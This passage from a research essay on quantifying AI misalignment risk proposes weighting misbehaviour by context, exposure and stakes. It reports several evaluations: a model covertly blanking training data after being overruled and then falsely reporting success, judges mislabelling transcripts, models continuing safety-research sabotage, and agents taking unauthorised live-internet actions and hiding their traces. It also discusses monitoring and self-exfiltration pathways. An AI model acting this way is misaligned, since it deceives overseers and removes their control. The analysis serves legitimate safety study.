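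This also makes Soares's two 95 per cent estimates easier to understand. If premise 3 is read literally, his first estimate is easy to accept, but his second implies that systems which seek power only occasionally would almost certainly cause a catastrophe. He may believe this, since he expects civilisation to respond so incompetently that people could fail at alignment even if it isn't very hard.

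Garfinkel would remove premise 4. He finds it hard to score separately from premise 5, because a trillion dollars of damage could come from a financial crash, a pandemic, a war or a bad policy, and some of these would require much more frightening misalignment than others. Carlsmith agreed that there was some ambiguity. Removing the premise would avoid one difficult multiplication, but a forecaster who reads premise 3 literally would then have to estimate the probability of going from "seeks power on at least one input" to the disempowerment of humanity in a single step.

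### Estimates that rise with capability

All of these credences are for the period up to 2070. *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, instead gives estimates for three levels of AI ability to speed up AI research and development. It puts the risk of misalignment at 0.25 per cent for systems that make this work three times as fast, 5 per cent for systems that make it ten times as fast, and 25 per cent for systems just capable enough to do all of it without people. These estimates, which it describes as very uncertain, are conditional on the company making no special effort against hidden, serious misalignment but still taking precautions that are useful for other reasons.

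These figures measure how bad the total risk is compared with an AI takeover, not the probability that a system is misaligned. A risk of 5 per cent is as bad as a 5 per cent chance of takeover. A system that damaged a company's safety research without taking over would count as a fraction of a takeover. The 0.25 per cent could therefore come from a 5 per cent chance of a misaligned system whose effects are, on average, a twentieth as bad as takeover, or from a 50 per cent chance of one whose effects are a two-hundredth as bad.

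Redwood Research also uses a yes-or-no property it calls egregious misalignment, which applies to a system misaligned enough to strategically deceive its developers and work against them. This is close to *strategic misalignment*, the term used below for stable misaligned goals that a system pursues across contexts and hides when acting on them wouldn't be to its advantage. A system that grabbed power on a few odd inputs, with no plan to deceive anyone, would fail Carlsmith's test without being egregiously misaligned.

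Redwood Research expects egregious misalignment to become plausible (more than 5 per cent likely) substantially before the total risk is more than 3 per cent as bad as takeover. It is less confident of this order if AI systems keep reasoning in text that people can read, because egregious misalignment might then become plausible only once systems are very capable and widely trusted. The gap exists because the total risk depends on misalignment and on two other things that will increase with capability: how much work and freedom to act systems are given, and how good they are at gaining power if they try. The total risk rises a hundredfold from the first level of ability to the last, but Redwood Research doesn't divide the increase among the three causes.

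Anthropic's April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview also relies partly on the yes-or-no question of whether the model is "coherently misaligned". As a Redwood Research post explains, Anthropic argues that its assessment would probably have detected coherent misalignment. Anthropic concludes that the model has no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. The argument about coherent misalignment can't support that whole conclusion by itself, because a model with no hidden long-term goals might still seek power on rare inputs that the testing missed.

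## How would an estimate weigh how often, how widely and where a system misbehaves?

A model that has no hidden long-term goals but seeks power on a few rare inputs might be almost harmless or extremely dangerous, depending on how often it makes an attempt, how many opportunities people give it, and what an attempt could achieve. A forecaster could estimate these three factors separately and combine them, instead of asking whether the model is misaligned.

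### The weighted sum

The forecaster starts by dividing the system's work into *contexts*. A context is a class of similar inputs, together with the tools, permissions and oversight the system has when it receives them. Summarising public web pages might be one context, and editing the code that trains a company's next model might be another. Each context *c* has its own exposure, *n_c*, rate, *p_c*, and *stakes*, *s_c*, where the stakes are the probability that one attempt leads to the catastrophe in question.

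An input leads to catastrophe only if the system makes an attempt and the attempt has that result, so *p_c* × *s_c* takes the place of *p* in 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance of at least one failure. Multiplying together the chances of getting through each context safely (written Π) and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of at least one catastrophe:

1 − Π (1 − *p_c* × *s_c*)^(*n_c*)

When this chance is small, it is very close to the expected number of catastrophes, which the forecaster gets by adding up (Σ) the contexts:

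Σ *n_c* × *p_c* × *s_c*

The first formula still assumes independence, which fails if many attempts share a cause.

The yes-or-no test amounts to setting the stakes to 1 in every context, so that every attempt counts equally. The formula then gives the chance of at least one attempt, which is the chance that the system turns out to be practically PS-misaligned.

Nuclear engineers have long analysed risk in a similar way. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, argue that a risk analysis answers what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. They represent each scenario as a triplet of a description, a probability and an amount of damage, and define risk as the whole set of triplets. A scenario such as "pipe break" is a category that covers breaks of many sizes, much as a context covers many inputs.

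Risk is often defined as the probability of an undesired event multiplied by its consequences, according to TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page from an engineering textbook. Kaplan and Garrick find this simpler definition misleading because it makes a rare disaster equivalent to a frequent nuisance. They prefer a "risk curve", which shows, for every possible amount of damage, the probability of at least that much.

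The weighted sum looks like the multiplication they object to, but its stakes are a probability, not an amount of damage. It approximates the height of the risk curve at one point, where the damage is an existential catastrophe. The running product in Carlsmith's chain gives two points on such a curve, 13.5 per cent for more than a trillion dollars of damage and 5.4 per cent for the permanent disempowerment of humanity. A forecaster who calculates only the probability of catastrophe leaves out the rest of the curve, so a system that does $50 billion of damage every year but could never do anything worse would score zero. That is fine for an estimate of existential risk, but a regulator would want more of the curve.

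### Two systems that misbehave equally often

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two AI agents each carry out a billion tasks. Nearly all the tasks are ordinary, such as tidying a spreadsheet, and an attempt to gain power during one of them has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to catastrophe. Each agent's other 10,000 tasks are sensitive because they let it reach the servers that store an advanced model's weights, and an attempt during one of these has a one-in-10,000 chance of doing so.

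System A makes 1,000 attempts to seek power, all in ordinary tasks. System B makes none in ordinary tasks but makes an attempt in one out of ten sensitive tasks, also about 1,000 in total. Both therefore seek power in one task out of a million on average, and both fail the test for practical PS-alignment. A tester who drew a million tasks at random would expect to see one attempt from either system. The table adds System C, which makes attempts at this same rate in every kind of task.

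| | Attempts in ordinary tasks | Attempts in sensitive tasks | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1,000 | 0 | 1 in a million |
| System B | 0 | 1,000 | 9.5% |
| System C | about 1,000 | 0.01 | 2 in a million |

System A's risk of catastrophe is 1,000 × 10⁻⁹, or one in a million. For System B, the expected number of catastrophes is 10,000 × 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.1, which gives a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one. System B is therefore about 95,000 times as likely to cause a catastrophe, although the two systems have the same average failure rate.

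The difference comes from the relationship between rate and stakes. Let *N* be the total number of inputs, and let *p̄* and *s̄* be the average rate and average stakes over all of them. Then

Σ *n_c* × *p_c* × *s_c* = *N* × (*p̄* × *s̄* + Cov(*p*, *s*)).

Cov(*p*, *s*), the covariance of rate and stakes, is the average of (*p* − *p̄*) × (*s* − *s̄*) over all inputs. It is positive if the system tends to misbehave more often when the stakes are higher, negative if it tends to do so when they are lower, and zero if rate and stakes are unrelated.

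In the example, all three systems have an average rate of 10⁻⁶ and average stakes of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Multiplying these averages by a billion tasks gives a risk of two in a million. This is correct for System C, whose covariance is zero, but twice the true figure for System A. System B has an expected 0.1 catastrophes, and all but 0.000002 of that comes from the covariance term. If a company reports only that its model seeks power once in a million tasks, nobody can tell whether the risk is negligible or about one in ten.

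### Would a system misbehave where the stakes are highest?

There is some reason to expect the covariance to be positive, at least for systems that plan. Carlsmith (2025), in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, says that some of his earlier work left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague. An AI system has to prefer its best "rogue" option (its best way of seeking power against its designers' intentions) to the best alternative, so it isn't enough for power to be useful to it.

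In his example, an employee could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She thinks she has a 50 per cent chance of getting away with it, and if she does, she'll have to leave the country and live under a false name. Whether she tries depends on how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, how badly she wants to avoid prison, and how happy she is with her job.

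If the company improves its security and her chance of success falls to one in 1,000, she also becomes less likely to try. In the weighted sum, the chance of success affects the stakes directly and the rate through her incentives, so places with weak security tend to have both high stakes and a high rate. The same should be true of an AI system that weighs its options. At the extreme, a system with strategic misalignment, meaning stable hidden goals, might misbehave only when it expected to succeed.

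Carlsmith distinguishes *motivation control*, which shapes what an AI system wants, from *option control*, which shapes what it can do. He thinks discussions of alignment have focused too much on extreme versions of each, such as an AI that people could trust with any amount of power, or security that would hold against an AI with the worst possible motives. Societies prevent most crime with a mixture of the two, such as teaching children that stealing is wrong and locking doors. The weighted sum can represent such mixtures because halving the rate of misbehavior in a context reduces that context's contribution as much as halving the stakes.

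A system that misbehaves because of a quirk of its training is less likely to do so mainly when the stakes are high. It might misbehave only when a document contains a strange phrase, which might be as common in spreadsheets as on sensitive servers. Companies could even make the covariance negative by testing a system hardest on the tasks where failure would be worst. So the sign of the covariance depends on the particular system and how people use it, and has to be determined empirically.

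### Safe and dangerous inputs

In his 2025 essays, Carlsmith distinguishes dangerous inputs, where rogue behaviour could succeed, from safe ones, where it couldn't. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, an "input" includes the system's whole situation: the text it receives, its history and the actions open to it. This is closer to what his 2021 report calls a context than to what it calls an input. As with practical PS-alignment, only the inputs that the system will actually encounter matter.

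He separates them because developers can safely test an AI system on a safe input, where it can't do anything terrible even if it tries, but can't test whether it would turn down a real chance to take over the world without giving it that chance. So they have to train and test on safe inputs and hope the good behaviour carries over, and if they're wrong they may not get to try again. He notes that this needn't always be hard. For example, he is quite confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him if given the chance, even though Bob has never had one.

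An input can be dangerous in testing or safe in deployment. An AI system might get a chance to copy itself out of a badly secured training environment, while a deployed system might have so much oversight that every input is safe. Of two indistinguishable inputs, one could be safe and the other dangerous because a company has enough reviewers to check only the first. Inputs that used to be safe also become dangerous as systems become more capable. For example, a conversation with an ordinary chatbot is safe, but it might not be if the chatbot were superhumanly persuasive.

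Carlsmith also distinguishes local from global vulnerability. If an AI system could manipulate its own training to protect its values from change, but couldn't escape or take over, its developers have a local vulnerability. The vulnerability is global if failing to control the system would carry a real chance of irrecoverably losing control over AI. A weighted estimate of existential risk gives most weight to contexts with a global vulnerability, but a local one could still matter if it led to a global one later.

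Classifying inputs as safe or dangerous is like using two contexts and setting the stakes in one of them to zero. This works for System B, because all of its attempts are in sensitive tasks. It would miss half the risk from System C, because ordinary tasks are each 100,000 times less dangerous than sensitive ones but about 100,000 times as common. Carlsmith defines a dangerous option as one with a "non-trivial" probability of success, and whether a probability is trivial depends partly on how many times a system will have the option.

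In his essay, he also wonders whether it would be simplest to treat each copy of a model as a different AI, so that a thousand copies would count as a thousand systems, though he suspects this will have some counterintuitive results. This choice doesn't affect the weighted sum, since a billion inputs contribute the same amount whether one copy receives them or a thousand copies share them.

### Anthropic's two assessments

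Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its April report on Claude Mythos Preview, may be the closest thing to this method in practice. The model can cause harm only if it attempts a harmful action and the action succeeds, so Anthropic assesses these two conditions separately. It uses tests, training data and records of internal use to assess how likely the model is to make an attempt. It also assesses how likely an attempt would be to get past the company's monitoring and security. It applies both assessments to six "pathways" to harm.

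The table shows how many misaligned actions each pathway would involve, and how much reassurance Anthropic takes from its monitoring and from the evidence that the model wouldn't try. The table leaves out the other factors Anthropic rates.

| Pathway | Misaligned actions required | Unlikely to try | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing deliberately poor work across safety research | Very many small ones | Moderate | Weak |
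| Sabotaging selected safety research | A few well-chosen ones | Moderate | Moderate |
| Leaving weaknesses in code for later models to exploit | Many attempts, careful strategy or both | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoning the training data of later models | More data than one session could produce | Moderate | Weak |
| Copying itself to outside servers and operating there | Several highly suspicious ones, then sustained effort | Moderate | Weak |
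| Running unmonitored inside the company | One successful launch could be serious | Weak | Weak |

A single overall rate would be of little use for this list. A model that did poor work on one safety task in 10,000 would barely slow the research down, but a model that launched an unmonitored copy of itself once in 10,000 opportunities might cause serious trouble. Anthropic also doubts that a model that copied itself to outside servers could do much major or irreversible harm, and counts this as a moderate reason for reassurance about that risk.

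The report also illustrates why the rate of misbehavior isn't enough to estimate risk. Anthropic calls Mythos Preview its best-aligned model yet, but says it probably also poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it has released. It compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but can endanger clients more because they hire the guide for harder climbs. In the weighted sum, if a better-aligned model has half the rate of misbehavior but people give it four times as many sensitive tasks, the risk from those tasks doubles.

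Assessing attempts and success separately could miss the covariance between them. Suppose a model rarely makes an attempt, and monitoring catches 99 per cent of attempts in general. If the model only makes attempts where there is no monitoring, monitoring will catch none of them. Anthropic expects that contexts that trigger misbehaviour will rarely also be good opportunities to do damage, but it considers this possible and sees some reason to expect a correlation between the two. Working pathway by pathway helps because assessors can then consider attempts and safeguards for the same kind of action together.

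Anthropic also suggests roughly measuring how "coherent" a model's misalignment is by the fraction of possible inputs that trigger misaligned computations. It thinks a larger fraction is generally more dangerous, because the model is more likely to be misaligned when its best opportunities arise, and because many small actions could add up. But if the fraction is small, tests are less likely to find the inputs that matter. System B would look very good by this measure because it is misaligned on only 0.001 per cent of the tasks it receives, even though misalignment is dangerous on those tasks.

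The pathways in Anthropic's method end in situations that make a later disaster more likely, not in the disaster itself. To estimate existential risk, a forecaster would also need to multiply the probability that an attempt succeeds by how much success would raise the risk. The method gives priority to pathways that could greatly increase the likelihood of major harm, for example by raising the chance of a global catastrophe by half or more. If that chance were 2 per cent to begin with, a successful attempt might raise it to 3 per cent, so the added risk would be the probability of success multiplied by one percentage point.

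Anthropic concludes that the overall risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models", without giving a number. This is reasonable for a judgement built from factors rated "weak" or "moderate", which nobody knows how to multiply. But the conclusion is hard to check or to compare with Carlsmith's percentages, because one reader might take "very low" to mean one in a thousand and another one in a million.

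### A graded score without stakes

Some graded measures of misalignment do not measure danger. In *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) point out that most earlier work treats misalignment as a property of a whole AI system, and often as a binary one. Their score depends on the group of humans and AI systems being considered and on the "problem area". Within a given area, it is the probability that two randomly chosen members of the group have incompatible goals. Two agents can therefore be in conflict in one area but not in another.

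Suppose 99 people share a goal and one AI system has a goal that conflicts with it. A random pair includes the AI 2 per cent of the time, so the score is 2 per cent, whether the AI recommends films or runs the electrical grid. Kierans and colleagues let each agent weight an area by how much the agent cares about it, but no weight can be more than 1, so the weights can't raise the score above 2 per cent. The score is a sensible measure of conflict in a population, but not of what one hostile member could do.

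Their overall score is also an average across problem areas, so adding nine areas with no conflict would reduce a score of 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent. The weighted sum doesn't have this problem, because a harmless context leaves the total unchanged.

### What the method costs

The most obvious drawback is that a forecaster has to estimate many more numbers. Dividing deployment into 50 contexts, each with its own exposure, rate and stakes, requires 150 estimates in place of Carlsmith's three credences for premises 3 to 5. If the three estimates for a context could each be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, their product could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Independent errors would partly cancel, but the product would typically still be uncertain by a factor of about 50 either way.

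Using average values for the unknown numbers doesn't solve this. Suppose a forecaster is 90 per cent sure that the expected number of catastrophes is 0.001, but thinks there's a 10 per cent chance that it is 5. The average is about 0.5, which the formula would turn into a 39 per cent chance of catastrophe. The right answer is about 10 per cent, because there's only a 10 per cent chance of being in the bad situation. Kaplan and Garrick handle this by keeping the two kinds of uncertainty separate. They give each scenario a frequency, which is how often it would happen if people could repeat the same course of action many times, and a probability distribution over that frequency.

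Some critics would object to doing this sort of calculation without good data. According to *On how to conceptualise and describe risk*, Stirling argued in 2007 that risk assessment is irrational, unscientific and potentially misleading without strong knowledge of the probabilities and outcomes. Estimates of AI catastrophe fall short of that standard. Nobody has observed a power-seeking attempt that led to an existential catastrophe, so the stakes can't be estimated from past frequencies.

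The estimate can also change with how tasks are grouped into contexts. If a forecaster put System B's ordinary and sensitive tasks into one context and multiplied the averages, the estimate would fall from 9.5 per cent to two in a million. In principle, the forecaster can get the correct answer by splitting contexts until rate and stakes no longer vary together within any of them, but every split leaves less data for each context. Someone who wanted a low estimate could choose broad contexts, and the choice might look natural.

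An estimate also has to account for contexts nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick discuss a critic of reactor safety studies who worries only about the scenarios missing from the list. They propose adding a scenario called "other" and estimating its probability in the same way as the rest, using the fact that nothing of the kind has happened yet. This works better for a reactor design that has run for decades than for a new AI model that companies are putting to new uses. Anthropic gives an example of an "other" context, in which staff start using the model with new software and it behaves in ways nobody has seen before.

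Finally, the stakes depend on safeguards, which change. If a monitor stopped 99 per cent of System B's attempts, the risk would fall from 9.5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. But the company might respond to the lower estimate by giving the system more sensitive tasks or spending less on monitoring, which would make the estimate inaccurate.

Misbehaviour can also lead people to improve the safeguards. Anthropic expects that catching even a small share of attempts to sabotage safety research would probably prevent serious harm from such sabotage, because the company would then look for similar attempts. Suppose the company has only a 5 per cent chance of catching each of System B's attempts, but shuts the system down the first time it catches one. System B would then make about 20 attempts instead of 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 0.2 per cent. The stakes of the five-hundredth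 attempt are usually zero, because the system usually isn't running by then. But small acts of sabotage that are harmless individually could become dangerous in large numbers. In both cases, no single value of *s_c* is right for every attempt in a context.

### Does a single credence avoid these problems?

A single credence depends on all the same unknowns but doesn't show them. Carlsmith's credences imply a 26 per cent chance of premises 4 and 5 if the earlier premises hold. If someone reached this figure by imagining one set of rates, exposures and stakes, the weighted sum would have to be about 0.3. Suppose they expect AI systems to receive a million dangerous inputs, with a one-in-1,000 chance that an attempt on any of them ends in catastrophe. They must then be assuming about three attempts per 10,000 such inputs. If they expect a billion dangerous inputs, the rate must be about three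 in ten million. Writing out the weighted sum makes these assumed rates visible. They may find one believable and the other absurd, and they can compare both with the rates that developers measure in current models.

Kaplan and Garrick answer their critics in a similar way. They argue that an incomplete list of scenarios can't be a reason to reject nuclear power in particular, since an analysis of any alternative would be incomplete too. They tell people who refuse to use probability because they lack data that without enough data "there is nothing else one can do but use probability".

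A single credence still has some advantages. It can draw on evidence that isn't specific to any one context, such as how quickly governments have reacted to past accidents. A table of 150 guesses may also look more rigorous than it is.

 

But a forecaster doesn't need to estimate all 150 numbers accurately. In the example, even if a system sought power in ordinary tasks a hundred times as often as System A does, those tasks would add only about 0.01 per cent to the risk. A rough upper limit is enough for ordinary tasks, so the forecaster can spend nearly all the effort on the 10,000 sensitive ones.

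## How often do current models misbehave, and in which situations?

Estimating a rate for those sensitive tasks requires observing what models do in particular contexts. Developers and outside testers now publish such rates, usually as a share of simulated runs. The published rates range from zero to 100 per cent, and much of this variation comes from differences in the situations testers set up and in what they count as misbehaviour.

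Researchers can test how much the situation matters by changing one feature of it and keeping everything else the same. In one experiment, they changed a single sentence. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) varied 12 features of a model's environment, six of which it classes as strategic, and used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature changes the model's tendency to take unauthorised actions.

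### One sentence in a prompt

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked models to grade 18 transcripts of another AI system at work. Companies use model judges like this to choose training data or to decide which transcripts a person should look at. In every transcript, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. Some instructions involved experiments meant to distress AI systems, and others involved surveillance of citizens. The judge had to decide whether Sonnet 4.6 had followed its instructions, and the correct answer was always no.

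In the standard version, the researchers told the judge that transcripts labelled "non-compliant" would be used to discourage similar behaviour in future models. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 86 per cent of its 90 attempts. Its error rate fell to 17 per cent when the researchers reversed the consequence, so that the "compliant" label would discourage the behaviour, and to 28 per cent when they removed the sentence about consequences. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74 per cent in the standard version to 3 per cent in the reversed one.

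Some of these errors look like confusion about the question. When the prompt didn't mention a consequence, the judges that got it wrong usually argued that refusing was a way of complying with some higher rule. But in the standard version, judges often acknowledged the refusal in their reasoning and then gave the wrong label to protect behaviour they approved of. A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 7 per cent, largely because it then failed to give a usable label in 76 per cent of attempts, mostly by refusing to label, which Anthropic allows. Even when they could answer "decline to label", several Claude models gave the wrong label in 4 to 27 per cent of attempts.

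The 86 per cent rate comes from grading transcripts that the researchers chose because Claude models tend to care about the issues in them. On the same transcripts, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was wrong 11 per cent of the time and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 1 per cent, but Lynch and colleagues warn that these two models might do worse on issues that matter more to them. Opus 4.8's score rose from 50 to 74 per cent when the researchers gave it more room to reason, because the original length limit had cut off some answers before the label.

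### An overruled objection

The same researchers built a longer test set in a fictional AI laboratory, with the tested model as the main research agent on a safety project. The team removes selected concepts from another model's internal workings during training, and now plans to remove concepts related to introspection. The agent's earlier messages show that it objected because it thought the trained model would be unable to withdraw consent. The project lead overruled it, restricted what it could post in the channel where the team makes decisions, and scheduled the training run for that night. The agent can still edit the project's code and files.

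In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that if it cancelled the job openly, its colleagues would just restart it. It replaced the data specifying what to remove with a blank version, so the training ran for three hours and removed nothing. It then reported that the training had completed successfully. It disclosed the change only when the project lead asked directly whether the summary had left anything out.

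Lynch and colleagues ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Another AI system, the auditor, conducted each run, and GPT-5.5 read the transcripts and classified what the model had done. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without authorisation in 19 of its 20 runs, covertly in 11 and openly in eight. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, intervened covertly in one run and openly in ten. The other ten models showed no covert sabotage in their combined 200 runs.

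Those ten models did often intervene openly, for example by putting the job on hold and telling the team. They did so in 70 of the 200 runs, from two out of 20 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 13 out of 20 for Claude Opus 4.6. The covert figures measure how often models deceive their operators, and adding the open interventions gives how often they override a decision.

The 200 runs are also split into ten samples of only 20, and a model that covertly sabotaged one run in ten would still have a 12 per cent chance of sabotaging none of 20 runs. The classifications may contain errors too, because the model that produced them mislabelled some transcripts in the grading experiment.

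Lynch and colleagues searched for a scenario that produced failures by inventing situations, running them, reading the transcripts and revising the details, mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They caution that a low rate for another model may only mean they didn't find the version of the scenario that would make it fail. Opus 4.5 intervened openly in eight runs and covertly in none, so the search didn't guarantee covert sabotage even in the models they worked with most.

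*How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, acknowledges a common criticism of such work, that researchers find the bad behaviour by deliberately looking for it. This does limit how the results can be used. Gemini's 55 per cent is an estimate of its rate of covert sabotage in one context, which the researchers picked because something went wrong there, so it can't be used as an average over Gemini's work. A forecaster using the weighted sum still needs rates like this one, because a rare context could account for most of the risk.

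### Different scenarios rank the models differently

Comparing scenarios can show whether some models behave worse in general or only in particular situations. In another of Lynch and colleagues' tests, a startup founder who is closing his company asks an agent on his laptop to help hide a $35,000 payment to himself. The researchers counted how often each model tampered with company records that could be evidence against him, again in 20 runs per model.

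| | Unauthorised intervention in the laboratory, covert or open | Tampering with the founder's records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Grok 4.3 rarely overrode its operators in the laboratory scenario but nearly always helped the founder hide the evidence in the other. Sonnet 4.6 overrode the laboratory's decision in more than half its runs and never tampered with the founder's records. A model that does whatever its user asks will look good in the laboratory scenario and bad in the founder scenario, so averaging the two results would hide the problem in both.

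The same model can also fail in opposite ways within one scenario. In some runs GPT-5.5 helped the founder mislead his investors. In one run it refused to send them a misleading notice, and in another it contacted his lawyer and warned the investors from his laptop after he had told it to stop. Lynch and colleagues think it should simply have declined to help any further. The same starting point doesn't always lead to the same behaviour, so a rate for this scenario has to be a probability.

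### Sabotage that has already begun

AISI also tests whether models would sabotage safety research inside an AI company, but over a much wider range of situations. Souly, Kirk and colleagues' *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) found no confirmed sabotage by four models working as coding assistants. AISI's later *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* used 297 scenarios, which varied the purpose of the research, its methods and whether it threatened the continued operation of the model being tested. None of the four models tested (Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) started sabotaging anything unprompted. The AI judge flagged a few runs, but human reviewers concluded that it was wrong.

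AISI then gave the same models transcripts in which an agent had already begun to sabotage the research, and had them continue as if the earlier work were their own. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7 per cent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent, Opus 4.6 in 3 per cent and Opus 4.7 in none. When the transcript included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued it, the model's reasoning didn't match what it told users 65 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

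The 7 per cent rate applies only when sabotage is already under way. A model that never starts sabotage itself would face this situation only when taking over from something else, such as another model on the same project. If one research task in 10,000 reached Mythos Preview with sabotage already under way, it would continue the sabotage in about seven tasks per million. AISI suggests that models which continue sabotage might also be more likely to start it in untested situations, but says the relationship is unclear.

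Opus 4.6 appears both in these tests and in the fictional laboratory, where it openly overrode the team in 13 of 20 runs. The results don't necessarily conflict, because AISI looked for sabotage across many kinds of research, whereas Lynch and colleagues gave the model one task it had strong reason to object to and counted open interventions as well as covert ones. All the models AISI tested could also reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked, so finding no sabotage is less reassuring.

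### Nineteen actions in ten runs

In July 2026, models that AISI was testing took unauthorised actions against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge in which an agent had to find a way through a simulated computer network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, after giving the agents internet access and switching off the filters that developers use to block dangerous hacking. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet.

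In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project and used false identities to pressure the person who reviews changes, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only people's vigilance stopped the attempt.

Agents took at least one unsanctioned action in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, or 8 per cent. Dividing the total of 19 unsanctioned actions by 122 would overstate this rate, because several actions came from the same run. The 8 per cent figure also combines models with very different rates. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 must therefore account for the other nine runs with unsanctioned actions, out of its 43 runs, a rate of about 21 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in one of 35 runs, about 3 per cent, and the other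 five models in none of their 44.

The test conditions were unusual. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going outside the permitted scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions, though some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed. The prompt named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not. But OpenAI notes in its account of the tests that the agents received no explicit instructions on how they could use the open internet. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely the behaviour is in other contexts.

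### Is GPT-6 Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol?

In September, AISI reported on simulations in which an agent could attack software outside the scope of a security test without touching any live system. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. AISI had again switched off the filters meant to block this behaviour. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

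OpenAI's own tests put the two newer models in the opposite order, with Astra misbehaving less than Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the security company Socket, quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also ran a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more severe misaligned behaviour. In simulated browsing and office work, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions.

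Both organisations could be right. Suppose all of Sol's risk came from coding tasks like those in OpenAI's simulation and cybersecurity tasks like those in AISI's, and that Astra got the same number of each, with the same stakes. If the measured ratios held for this work, Astra would halve the risk from coding and multiply the risk from cybersecurity by about 4.6. It would be more dangerous overall if cybersecurity made up more than about 12 per cent of Sol's risk. With the filters switched on, the stakes of the cybersecurity tasks should be lower, and Astra might be safer overall.

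AISI provides another figure for Sol, from monitoring its cybersecurity tests for what it calls cheating. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that AISI defines this as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve the task's goal. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted it in 12.6 per cent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. AISI says every model it has tested for cheating has attempted it. Sol therefore has published or implied rates of 3, 6.3, 12.6 and 48 per cent, all for going beyond what testers had authorised in cybersecurity work. The testers set different tasks and counted different things, and attempting to cheat, for example, is much easier than completing an attack on somebody's software.

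### Does reaching past a limit count as power-seeking?

These are mostly rates of misbehaviour, but Carlsmith's premise 3 concerns misaligned power-seeking, which is narrower.

AISI says the agents in July acted as they did to complete the task. Their behavior can still count as power-seeking, even though they showed no sign of seeking power for its own sake, because Carlsmith's definition doesn't require that. His grid controller would meet the definition by hacking into extra computers just to serve town A better. An agent that takes over accounts or gains access to other people's machines to finish a test is doing the same on a small scale.

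The definition also requires that the behaviour come from a problem with the agent's objectives, which is harder to tell. An agent that sincerely believed it was in a simulation where everything was permitted would just be making a mistake, like Carlsmith's AI trader that misjudges a share price. AISI can't be certain when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world, and describes the evidence so far as mixed.

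Two details are evidence against an innocent mistake. When someone publicly challenged the agent's code in July, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. In the September simulations, Astra often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Neither detail settles why the model acted as it did, but an agent that gives weight to its operators' limits shouldn't need to hide what it did or rely on permission it doubts.

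The most serious of these cases therefore seem to meet Carlsmith's definition, though they involved little power. They resemble the police robot that pins down the wrong person more than a system trying to disempower humanity. An agent that seeks access only to finish a task may have no use for it afterwards, which would limit the stakes. But one of the July agents left accounts behind with instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used the accounts.

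Gemini's sabotage in the fictional laboratory is a less clear case of power-seeking, because it didn't gain any money, computers or access. But Carlsmith's examples of power-seeking include resisting retraining and misleading people about a system's goals. Gemini secretly stopped its operators from changing a model as they had decided to, which is close to both, although that model wasn't necessarily Gemini. The open interventions are weaker examples, since the team knew about them and could reverse them. Helping a founder hide a payment may be misaligned, but it isn't power-seeking, because any advantage goes to the founder.

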